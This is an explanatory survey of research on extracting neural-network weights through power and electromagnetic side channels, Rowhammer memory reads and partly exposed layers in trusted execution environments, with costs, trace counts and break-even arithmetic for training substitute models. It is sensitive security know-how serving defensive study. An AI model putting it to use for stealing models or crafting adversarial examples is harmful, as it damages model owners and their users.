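In a simulation without noise, an attacker needs about 5,000 measurements of the victim's power use to make a working copy of an eight-layer image classifier. With realistic noise, more than 12 million measurements recover only about a third of the weights in a network's first layer. An older attack that read a computer's memory found about 90% of the most significant weight bits of a 21-layer network, but it took ten days and needed a program running on the victim's machine.

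An attacker who holds or shares the machine doesn't depend on what a service returns, so rounding or hiding the scores offers no protection. The attacker instead needs traces, days of measurement and computing, and laboratory equipment. Because the hardware processes the actual weights, its leaks can in principle reveal the victim's exact parameters, whereas queries can recover only one of many equivalent sets.

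### What leaks

A chip's power use and electromagnetic radiation vary slightly with the bits it processes. An attacker who knows the input can predict this variation for every possible value of a weight, then choose the value whose predictions best match the measurements. Security researchers first used this technique, called power analysis, to extract secret keys from ciphers.

Suppose power use rises with the number of ones in a product's binary form, and the attacker wants to know whether a weight is 3 or 5.

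| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | Product if the weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, or 11 in binary (2 ones) | 5, or 101 (2 ones) |
| 2 | 6, or 110 (2 ones) | 10, or 1010 (2 ones) |
| 3 | 9, or 1001 (2 ones) | 15, or 1111 (4 ones) |

No number of repeated measurements with inputs 1 and 2 can answer the question, but one clean measurement with input 3 does. The attacker therefore needs varied inputs as well as many traces.

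Each trace records one run of the victim, so a trace count is also a query count, though the attacker can ignore the answers. *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) says such attacks usually assume that the attacker is close to the device, that the device has no protection against these measurements, and that the attacker owns an identical device to practise on. To extract weights, the attacker also needs to know the inputs and the victim's architecture. One of the paper's examples is a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine.

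### Measurements without noise

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) tested how well power analysis could work under ideal conditions. It simulated an attacker who sees the exact bit count for every step of the victim's calculations, with no noise or timing errors. Real measurements are never this clean, but because the simulation has no measurement error, any difficulty that remains must come from the network itself.

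The attack recovers one weight at a time and uses each result to predict the next step of the calculation. The victims were trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that calculate with 16-bit numbers. Qaiss and colleagues left out the parameters of the normalisation layers, which rescale values between the other layers.

| Victim | Layers | Weights | Victim's accuracy | Traces for a copy of about equal accuracy |
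|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | more than 200,000 |

The first two results needed very few measurements for the number of weights involved. Using 5,000 traces for 550,000 weights is one trace per 110 weights, while computing the weights of a one-hidden-layer network from its outputs takes 12 queries per weight. A trace reveals more than an output because it contains a separate reading for every weight.

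The 5,000-trace copy is only approximate, and even 150,000 traces did not recover every weight of the small network exactly. By comparison, the same kind of noise-free attack recovers the full key of AES, a standard cipher, from fewer than ten traces.

### Why limited precision hides weights

A slightly wrong guess about a cipher's key gives completely different results because the cipher scrambles its data, but a network mostly multiplies and adds, so two nearly equal weights give nearly equal results. Rounding can make those results identical.

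For example, suppose a chip keeps three significant digits, roughly the precision of 16-bit numbers. The running total is 25.6, the next input is 2, and the attacker is deciding between weights of 0.412 and 0.413. The products are 0.824 and 0.826, which are still different at three digits. Adding them to the total gives 26.424 and 26.426, but the chip stores both as 26.4, so the two weights leave the same trace for this input.

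Qaiss and colleagues found that multiplication alone makes neighbouring weights indistinguishable for about 25% of inputs. This share rises to about 50% for the second weight in a sum, because the addition also rounds. It approaches 100% for weights late in a long sum, because the running total tends to grow and leaves less precision for each new product.

Rounding also explains why an approximate copy works so well. If two weights give the same rounded result on almost every input, choosing the wrong one hardly changes the network's behaviour. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running totals matched the originals again within a few additions. ReLU also removes some errors, because it outputs zero for both the right and wrong values when both are negative.

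Some errors still greatly reduce a copy's accuracy. Copies made with 6,000 and 7,000 traces were much less accurate than the one made with 5,000 because the attack had reversed the signs of all the weights for one class in the last layer. A few labelled images per class are enough to find and correct this mistake.

The number of traces needed also depends on the leakage model. The 5,000-trace result assumes that power use depends on how many bits change when a new total replaces the old one. When Qaiss and colleagues assumed instead that power use depends on the number of ones in the new total, they needed 20,000 traces to make a copy of similar accuracy.

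### Why deeper layers take more traces

A classifier discards detail, for instance by giving thousands of different cat photographs the same label. Its deeper layers therefore receive less varied numbers, many of them zero. In the example with weights of 3 and 5, this is like a layer that only receives inputs of 1 and 2.

With 10,000 traces, an attacker using natural images got far fewer wrong weights in the deep layers than one using random pixels. Qaiss and colleagues drew most of their images from CIFAR-5M, a set of 5 million images made to resemble those in CIFAR-10.

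For the larger networks, the attack also had to choose which position in the image to use for each weight. A convolutional layer applies the same small group of weights at many positions, and some positions receive more varied numbers than others. The attack on VGG-11 failed with 40,000 traces when it always used the same position, but succeeded with 20,000 when it used the most varied position for each weight. Some weights in one of the last layers were not recovered because their inputs were always zero, but this also means they have no effect on the output.

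In VGG-11, approximate recovery took 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth, but the evidence for a steady rate is thin. If the number kept doubling with each layer, the eleventh would need 256,000 traces, but 20,000 were enough for a working copy of the whole network.

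The number of layers still seems to matter much more than the number of weights. ResNet-18 has only about 13% more weights than VGG-11, but an attempt to copy it with ten times as many traces failed. Going from eight layers to eleven quadrupled the number of traces needed. At that rate of growth, a network with 21 layers would need about 2 million traces. The failed attempt used 200,000 traces and about 2,400 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), which cost more than $5,000.

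### What noise does

Qaiss and colleagues then added random noise to the small network's traces. They measured the noise in the same units as the bit counts, which can't exceed 16 for a 16-bit number. With a standard deviation of 4, they needed about 200,000 traces to make a working copy, instead of 5,000. With 8, they needed about 400,000, and with 16, even 800,000 were not enough.

Real measurements appear to be far noisier. Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level of 850 by adjusting their simulation until it matched an earlier physical experiment. At that level, an attack using 12.24 million traces recovered 33.9% of the first-layer weights and 1.74% of the second-layer weights of a trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier. Recovery was similarly low for the first layer of their own small network, at 38.3%.

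This estimate is indirect and depends on one measurement set-up, so better equipment could lower it. However, Qaiss and colleagues found that a complete extraction would fail even if the estimate were much lower, and they doubt that cleaner signals and more traces will be enough.

### What earlier attacks recovered

In the physical experiment behind that estimate, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (*BarraCUDA*, 2023) measured the electromagnetic radiation of two small Nvidia GPUs of the kind found in drones and smart cameras. On one, they extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an EfficientNet with 16-bit weights. They needed up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to collect and one or two more to align. On the other, they extracted 316 8-bit weights from a single layer with up to 3 million traces.

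After the measurements, each 16-bit weight still took six minutes to compute. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, although an attacker could divide the work among many. Horvath and colleagues said that extracting a full model was beyond their resources but that a well-funded company or state could do it.

They also expected that deeper layers would need no more traces than the first two. The later simulation, which shares three authors with *BarraCUDA*, contradicts this. The two experiments made different assumptions:

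| | BarraCUDA | *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | measured on real GPUs | simulated, with and without noise |
| Victim's weights | random | trained |
| Inputs | random | mostly natural images |
| Earlier weights used to find the next one | the true values | the attack's own results |
| Target | one or two layers | every layer |

When Qaiss and colleagues used BarraCUDA's assumptions at the estimated noise level, the attack recovered 85.76% of the first-layer weights and 76.39% of the second-layer weights. With a trained victim model, natural images and the attack's own earlier results, it recovered only 33.9% and 1.74%. Several assumptions changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered most.

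Random weights are a poor test of deeper layers too. In the noise-free simulation, the values inside randomly weighted networks either grew too large for 16-bit numbers or shrank towards zero. The attack got every weight wrong by the fifth convolutional layer at the latest.

Most other published results are similarly limited. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues list 11 attacks that extract weights, and ten of them recovered at most eight bits of each weight.

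Newer attacks have reduced the number of traces without recovering much more of the network. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered one exact 32-bit weight from a 67-weight network on a microcontroller. They succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more. But they first collected 50,000 traces with known weights to learn how the device leaks. They collected these from the same board they attacked, whereas a real attacker would have to use a different one.

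In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted all 288 weights from the first layer of a two-layer network on a GPU. They report averages of both 100,000 and 300,000 traces, compared with millions for BarraCUDA. The attacker has to choose the numbers that enter the layer, which isn't possible with a language model because it first converts text into fixed lists of numbers.

They also measured a GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, from one metre away and through glass. After 2 million traces, they tried to identify one weight in each of three matrices, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it. The correct value ranked first of 5,106 candidates in one matrix and close to the top in the other two. Horvath and colleagues say this leak is not yet practical to exploit, and that extracting a full model remains a challenge even at close range.

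### Reading switches instead of weights

An attacker can also recover weights using much simpler information from the hardware. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) use electromagnetic traces only to tell whether a neuron is in the same state, on or off, for two different inputs. They use this to find the inputs at which each neuron switches, then compute the weights from those points, much as query-based attacks on ReLU networks do.

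This approach has copied whole trained networks designed for a microcontroller. The copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1.7 million parameters had 93.2% fidelity, and the copy of a shortened MobileNet (a compact image classifier) with 5,234 parameters had 88.4%. It avoids much of the difficulty with nearly equal weights, because the trace only has to show which side of the threshold a neuron is on.

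Reading weights from hardware still takes many runs of the victim model. The attacker needs at least one switching point for each parameter and finds each point by repeatedly halving the search range. At 20 halvings per point, which locate it to about one part in a million, the larger network would take roughly 34 million runs. Each switch would probably also be harder to observe on a busy GPU than on the microcontroller.

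### Reading bits from shared memory

Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSteal*, took weights from memory instead of observing the calculation. Their attacker knows the architecture of the victim's model and runs an ordinary program on the same computer, as a customer of a shared server might. The attack exploits Rowhammer, a weakness in which heavy use of one row of memory cells disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. Whether a bit in the attacker's own memory flips depends partly on the bits stored next to it, so the flips reveal information about the victim's data.

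The main victim model was a ResNet-18 with 11 million 8-bit weights. After about 4,000 rounds, each with one run of the victim, the attack had recovered about 90% of the weights' most significant bits. This took 10.4 days when the attack focused on those bits and 17.3 days when it targeted all bits. The attack completely recovered 55% to 63% of the weights in each layer.

ResNet-18 is also the architecture on which power analysis failed with 200,000 noise-free traces. Depth was much less of an obstacle for DeepSteal, which recovered at least 88% of the most significant bits in every layer. It reads stored bits directly, so it doesn't need varied inputs or correct values for earlier weights, and rounding during the calculation doesn't affect it.

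Rakin and colleagues still had to train a substitute model to fill in what the recovered bits left out, because a most significant bit only narrows an 8-bit weight from 256 possible values to 128. The ten-day figure comes from one desktop computer with DDR3, an older type of memory. The attack could flip at least one cell in 71% of that computer's memory pages, and it would take a different amount of time on a computer with more or fewer such cells.

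## How does starting the substitute from recovered weights change the budget?

Starting from recovered weights saves the most queries when the attacker can easily recover nearly all of the victim's weights. In one experiment, an attacker who could read the unprotected layers of an image classifier needed fewer than 500 queries to train a substitute with 88% to 94% accuracy. When recovery takes days of measurement or reaches only a few layers, an attacker who just wants an accurate classifier would usually do better to label more images. Recovered weights seem more useful for making adversarial examples, although the published comparisons don't include the strongest prediction-only attacks.

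### What a recovered weight saves

Ordinary training learns every parameter from labels. An attacker who already has some of the victim's weights can keep them fixed and use the labels to learn the rest. For example, the 128-neuron digit classifier that Jagielski and colleagues attacked has 101,770 parameters, of which 100,480 are in the first layer. An attacker who knows that layer has 1,290 parameters left to learn.

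The remaining parameters are also easier to find than most. Once the first layer is fixed, the rest of the network is a linear model with 128 known inputs, so training avoids the instability that makes two ordinary runs produce different results.

Sometimes the attacker knows a weight only roughly, for instance that it is positive. A rough value can still serve as a starting point, but it may have to be fairly close to the true one. In Stanton and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, starting three-eighths of the way to the victim's trained weights was close enough, but starting a quarter of the way was not.

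The number of unknown parameters is a poor predictor of how many queries are needed, though. With plenty of unlabelled images, 250 queries were enough to train a CIFAR-10 substitute to 88% accuracy, even though the network has far more than 250 parameters.

### A break-even rule

Recovery pays for itself if it costs less than the queries and labels it saves. For the same accuracy or fidelity, the attacker compares two totals:

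R + c·q₁ + p·n₁ < c·q₀ + p·n₀

R is the cost of recovering the weights, c is the price of a query and p is the price of labelling one public example. The attacker needs q₁ queries and n₁ labelled examples when starting from the recovered weights, or q₀ and n₀ otherwise. Labelled public examples are counted separately from queries because the attacker can get them without using the victim model.

Suppose recovery costs $500 and reduces the number of queries from 20,000 to 500, with no labelled data in either case. At 1 cent a query, the 19,500 saved queries are worth $195, so recovery costs more than it saves. At 5 cents they are worth $975, and the attacker saves $475 overall.

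If the attacker computes the weights from queries alone, the rule has no money term. Recovery is then worthwhile when the queries it uses, plus those still needed to train the substitute, total fewer than q₀.

### Learning the rest of a computed network

Jagielski and colleagues combined weight recovery with training to correct the weights their attack occasionally got wrong. A wrong weight also makes the neuron's bias wrong, because the attack calculates the bias by setting the neuron's total to zero at a critical point. If a weight is off by 0.2 and its input pixel has the value 3 at the critical point, the bias is off by 0.6. That error shifts the neuron's total for every image, whereas the wrong weight alone would affect only images in which that pixel is nonzero.

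Their hybrid attack keeps the recovered first layer and adds one adjustable correction per neuron. It then trains those corrections together with the second layer, to minimise the average over the training images of

‖ f(x) − [W₁ · ReLU(Ax + B + W₀) + W₂] ‖

Here f(x) is the victim's output, A and B are the recovered weights and biases, W₀ holds the corrections, and W₁ and W₂ are the second layer. For the 128-neuron network, training has to fit 1,418 parameters, or 1.4% of the total.

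According to the paper's text, this raised the fidelity of a 128-neuron copy from 80% to 99.75%. The paper's tables show a much smaller effect:

| Parameters | Queries | Fidelity, weights computed only | Fidelity, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 600,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 (128 neurons) | 1.2 million | 99.98% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 2.4 million | – | 99.95% |
| 400,000 | 4.8 million | – | 99.31% |

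The 99.98% is an average over five extractions. If one of them had reached only 80%, the average could not have exceeded 96%, so the 80% run was not among the five. The training stage is therefore best seen as a safeguard against an occasional bad recovery. In a typical run at this size, it corrects about two test images in 10,000.

Starting the substitute from recovered weights doesn't reduce the number of queries. Wherever the paper reports counts with and without training, they are the same, and they still come to 12 queries per parameter. The training stage either reuses stored answers or makes queries that the paper doesn't count. Querying all 60,000 MNIST training images would add 5% to the 1.2 million queries.

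By the break-even rule, an attacker shouldn't compute these weights. Moshruba and Parsa's prediction-only attack reached 96% fidelity on a larger MNIST classifier with 102,400 queries, less than a tenth as many as computing the weights takes. Even fidelity above 99% doesn't clearly justify the extra queries, since Stanton and colleagues reached it on another small MNIST victim with at most 758,000 labelled characters. Computing the weights makes sense for an attacker who needs the last fraction of a per cent of fidelity, or agreement on unusual inputs. Every adversarial example that Jagielski and colleagues made with their hybrid copies also fooled the victim.

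They also tried a hybrid that recovers no weights. It trains the substitute to match the victim's gradients as well as its outputs, an idea from Milli and colleagues. In preliminary experiments on Fashion-MNIST, this raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5%, but it requires the victim to return gradients, which few services do.

### Training from leaked bits

The DeepSteal attack reads individual bits of the victim's weights from shared memory. To train a working network from an incomplete set of these bits, Rakin and colleagues convert them into a range for each weight.

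An 8-bit weight can take any whole value from −128 to 127. If its most significant bit is 0, the weight lies between 0 and 127. If the next bit is 1, it lies between 64 and 127, and all eight bits give the exact value. The lowest bit alone barely narrows the range, because it shows only whether the weight is odd or even. The attack therefore uses a bit only if it also has all the bits above it.

Training then treats each weight according to what the attacker knows about it. Fully recovered weights stay fixed. Weights with no usable bits start at random and train normally. A partly recovered weight starts at the midpoint m of its range, and the loss includes a penalty for moving away from it:

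loss = classification loss + λ Σ |w − m|

If a training step pushes such a weight out of its range, the attack moves it back. The attack drops both the penalty and the limits for the last few passes so the weights can shift slightly.

The classification loss uses 4,096 labelled CIFAR-10 images, about 8% of the victim's training set. Their labels come from the public dataset, and the attacker never sees the victim's answers. Training therefore uses no victim queries, although the victim has to run about 4,000 times while the attacker collects the bits.

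These are the results for a ResNet-18 victim. The last column shows how often the victim still classified images correctly after the attacker altered them to fool the substitute, so lower figures are better for the attacker.

| Weights used | Days of recovery | Accuracy | Fidelity | Victim's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, architecture only | 0 | 72.68% | 73.59% | 62.58% |
| Top bits, 1,500 rounds | 3.9 | 77.00% | 78.24% | 54.80% |
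| Top bits, 3,000 rounds | 7.8 | 85.39% | 86.97% | 12.49% |
| Top bits, 4,000 rounds | 10.4 | 88.65% | 90.60% | 2.21% |
| All usable bits, 4,000 rounds | 17.3 | 89.15% | 90.64% | 1.89% |
| The victim's own weights | – | 93.16% | 100% | 0% |

The first four days of recovery add little to the substitute's accuracy, and most of the gain comes from the next four. This would fit the threshold that Stanton and colleagues found, though three data points can't establish one. Recovering the lower bits took another week and added half a percentage point. The lower bits helped more with a VGG-11 victim, raising accuracy from 79.84% to 84.67%.

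The benefit also varies with the task. On CIFAR-100, the leak raised the substitute's accuracy from 32.81% to 59.8%, compared with 69.7% for the victim. On traffic signs, a substitute trained without any leaked bits already had 98.67% accuracy, so the leak could add very little.

### How good is the substitute without the leak?

The rise from 72.68% to 89.15% depends on a weak baseline. Rakin and colleagues also compared DeepSteal with other ways of training on limited data, using a different architecture, WideResNet-28:

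| Training method | Labelled images | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4,000 | 86.51% | 87.37% |
| DeepSteal | 4,096 | 90.35% | 91.82% |
| MixMatch | 4,000 | 93.2% | 93.9% |

With about the same number of labels, ordinary training on this architecture is nearly 14 points more accurate than the ResNet-18 baseline. The leaked bits add less than four points over ordinary training on this architecture, compared with 16.5 over the ResNet-18 baseline.

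The figures for ordinary training and MixMatch match those that Jagielski and colleagues got with 4,000 victim queries. The labels therefore came from the victim in those two rows and from the public dataset in the DeepSteal row. MixMatch also learned from the remaining 46,000 or so unlabelled training images by guessing their labels, while DeepSteal used no unlabelled images. Rakin and colleagues suggest combining DeepSteal with MixMatch, which would probably work better than either alone.

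An attacker who has the unlabelled images can reach DeepSteal's accuracy cheaply. MixMatch reached 90.63% accuracy with 1,000 queries. Paying people 4 cents each to label those 1,000 images instead would cost $40. At the same price, DeepSteal's 4,096 labels would cost $164, not counting the cost of reading memory.

Without unlabelled images, starting from the leaked weights saves a little money. Oliynyk and colleagues' pretrained substitute reached 89.11% with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and 92.01% with 10,000, so reaching 90% should take fewer than 10,000 labels, which would cost at most $400. DeepSteal would save at most about $240 of that, and would take ten days or more on the victim's machine.

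Adversarial examples are a better reason to use leaked weights. Images altered using the WideResNet-28 substitute reduced the victim's accuracy to 0.16%, nearly as low as an attacker with the victim's own weights could expect. For a ResNet-18 victim, a substitute with a different architecture and no leaked weights reduced accuracy only to 20.47%. But the size of the advantage is uncertain because the comparison has no adversarial result for MixMatch. A substitute that agrees with the victim on 94% of test images might also produce strong adversarial examples.

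### Models with some layers in the open

Many phone apps run their models on the phone, where a determined owner can read the weights. A developer can hide a model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the device's owner can't read. Running a whole network there can make it about 50 times slower, so several designs protect only part of the network and leave the rest on the ordinary graphics processor. An attacker can copy the exposed part without measuring power or memory cells.

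Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, attacked five such designs. They started from a public pretrained model with the victim's architecture and replaced its layers with the victim's exposed layers wherever they could. They then trained this model on the victim's hard labels. The number of queries was less than 1% of the size of the victim's training set, which means fewer than 500 for CIFAR-10.

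The table shows the substitute's accuracy in per cent.

| What the protected area hides | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91 | 81.63 | 91.05 |
| The last layer | 87.55 | 70.11 | 86.28 |
| The first four layers | 93.94 | 78.01 | 30.88 |
| The largest 1% of weights | 89.92 | 74.84 | 14.31 |
| A random fifth of the layers | 92.61 | 79.28 | 93.10 |
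| The ReLU steps, with the other weights disguised | 91.58 | 78.51 | 91.03 |
| Everything | 19.88 | 15.41 | 12.07 |

The disguise in the second-to-last row adds random numbers to groups of weights and shuffles the groups. When two groups contain the same random numbers, subtracting one group from the other cancels them. The attacker can then restore the order by matching each group to the most similar one in the public model, which worked for more than 95% of the groups. This works because the victim started from that public model and its weights have changed little since.

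On ResNet-18, every design exposed enough weights for the attacker to make a good copy. The attack did much worse on ResNet-34 when the first four layers or the largest weights were hidden. With the largest weights hidden, the attacker had 99% of the weights but did barely better than one who had none. The victim's weights and public ones may not work together when mixed, and a few hundred labels are probably too few to fix that. An attacker who bases a query budget on the number of missing weights could therefore get it badly wrong.

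### How many queries do exposed layers save?

The bottom row of the table exaggerates the benefit of exposed weights. The attacker in that row also started from a public pretrained model but reached only 19.88% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Jagielski and colleagues got 53.35% with 250 queries and no pretraining, and Oliynyk and colleagues got 82.31% with 1,000 queries and a pretrained network. The experiments differ in victims and training settings, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a better-trained substitute would have done far better without the exposed weights.

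Oliynyk and colleagues' results provide a stronger baseline, because they also used a pretrained ResNet-18 and hard labels:

| Accuracy to match | Queries with exposed weights | Queries with a pretrained start only |
|---|---|---|
| 89.92% (largest weights hidden) | under 500 | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| 93.94% (first four layers hidden) | under 500 | 20,000 to 45,000 |

On this rough comparison, the exposed weights cut the number of queries by at least a factor of 10 in the first case and 40 in the second. The attacker still has to read them from the device, but that should take far less effort than spending ten days reading memory cells or collecting millions of power traces. Of the attacks that start from recovered weights, this one has the strongest case for saving more effort than it adds.

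It works well for reconnaissance too. With only the last layer hidden, the ResNet-18 substitute agreed with its CIFAR-10 victim on 88.97% of test images, and all of its adversarial examples fooled the victim. With everything hidden, fidelity was 20.16% and only 9.12% of the adversarial examples worked. (The published success rates for hiding the first four layers repeat the fidelity figures exactly, probably by mistake.)

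The saving shrinks slowly as the protected area grows. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a network's computation had to move into the protected area before the exposed weights stopped helping. The average was between 82% and 95%, depending on the design. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the figure was 100% for every design that could vary the amount.

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, TEESlice, shows that exposed weights help an attacker only if they contain something private. The developer exposes a public pretrained network that is never trained on private data, then trains small additional layers for the task and keeps them inside the protected area. An attacker who copies the exposed part gets only what was already available for download. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 victim, the substitute reached 31.40%. In further tests with budgets from 50 to 30,000 queries, Zhang and colleagues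 found no statistically significant difference between attacking TEESlice and attacking a fully hidden model.

### Retraining after partial power analysis

Power analysis usually recovers the early layers of a network before it fails on the deeper ones. Qaiss and colleagues tested whether an attacker can use those early layers. They kept the recovered layers, gave the remaining layers new random weights, and trained the network on labelled CIFAR-10 images until its accuracy was within 1.1 percentage points of the victim's. The attacker can tell where to stop because at the first failed layer the best guess for each weight no longer stands out clearly from the other guesses.

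On all three networks attacked, recovering more layers substantially reduced the number of labelled images needed, from a maximum of 50,000. It also made adversarial examples more likely to fool the victim. That advantage shrank as more layers had to be trained instead of recovered, until the substitute was little better than one trained from scratch.

Recovering the early layers takes few traces, but they contain only a small part of the network. In the noise-free simulation, approximately recovering the first five layers of VGG-11 took 5,000 traces. In the standard version of that network, those layers hold about 22% of the weights, so the other 78% still have to be learned through training.

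Public pretraining may offer much of the same benefit without any traces. Early layers tend to detect edges and textures that are useful for many tasks, and a network trained on ImageNet already has such layers. Qaiss and colleagues compare their method with training from scratch, so their comparison doesn't show how much the victim's early layers would add to a pretrained substitute.

The labels in this experiment came from the public dataset, so the experiment measures a saving in labelled data. An attacker without labels who sent the images to the victim instead would save the same number of queries, if the victim's answers work as well as the true labels.

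Collecting the traces could also supply some of those answers, since the method doesn't prevent the attacker from keeping the victim's label for each run. The full VGG-11 attack used 20,000 traces to make a copy with about the victim's 92.78% accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 93.35% with 20,000 hard labels and a pretrained substitute. They used the victim's own training images, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that an attacker who only wants accuracy could often do without the power measurements.

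Power analysis also fails the break-even rule when labels cost 4 cents each. At that price, 50,000 labels cost $2,000, while the 200,000-trace attack on ResNet-18 cost more than $5,000 in computing and didn't recover the whole network. Even if the recovered layers had replaced every label, the attack would have saved money only if labels cost more than 10 cents each. Stopping after the early layers would cost less, and some labels are far more expensive. At $1 a label, needing a tenth fewer of the 50,000 labels would save $5,000.

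### Starting where the victim started

An attacker who can't recover any trained weights may still know the weights the victim's training started from, because many developers fine-tune public models that anyone can download.

*Subliminal Learning* (2025) shows how much a shared start can matter. It trained a small network on MNIST digits, then trained a second network, on random noise inputs, to copy extra outputs of the first that were unrelated to the ten digits. The second network never trained on a digit or a digit label. It still classified more than half of the test digits correctly, but only when both networks had started from the same random weights.

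Its explanation is a result about small training steps. Suppose the victim and substitute both start at the same weights, and training then moves the victim's by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that shows how the outputs on the queried inputs respond to each weight. The victim's outputs now differ from the substitute's by about JΔ. A gradient step on the squared difference moves the substitute's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that direction and the victim's own movement is

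Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the step never moves the substitute away from the victim, whatever inputs the attacker sends. If both models start from the same weights, the substitute can therefore learn what the victim has learned even from queries far outside the victim's domain.

This is compatible with the Fashion-MNIST experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, in which sharing the victim's random initial weights didn't raise fidelity on test images, because the two experiments measure different things. A substitute that learns from noise can gain much more from a shared start than one that learns from the victim's own training images, which already gets most of the same information from the labels. The argument also holds only while the victim stays close to its starting weights, and a network trained from random weights usually moves far from them.

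Fine-tuning a pretrained model changes the weights much less than training from a random initialization, so a shared pretrained start is probably more useful to the attacker than a shared random one. The attacker can also get the pretrained weights without any queries, so R is zero in the break-even rule.

### Starting from a language model's output layer

The only language model weights that anyone has recovered through a commercial service are those of the output layer. *Clone What You Can't Steal* (2025) tests whether these weights help build a substitute. It first reconstructs the output layer from fewer than 10,000 queries that return the top logits, then trains the layers below it by distillation on public text. A six-layer substitute made this way had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) 7.31% higher than its six-layer victim's.

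The 10,000 queries cover only the recovery of the output layer. Distillation normally needs more queries to get the victim's outputs on the training text, and the perplexity figure alone doesn't show how many of those the recovered layer made unnecessary. For a large model, the reduction is likely to be small, because the output layer is a small part of the model and a public language model would provide a reasonable starting point for the rest.
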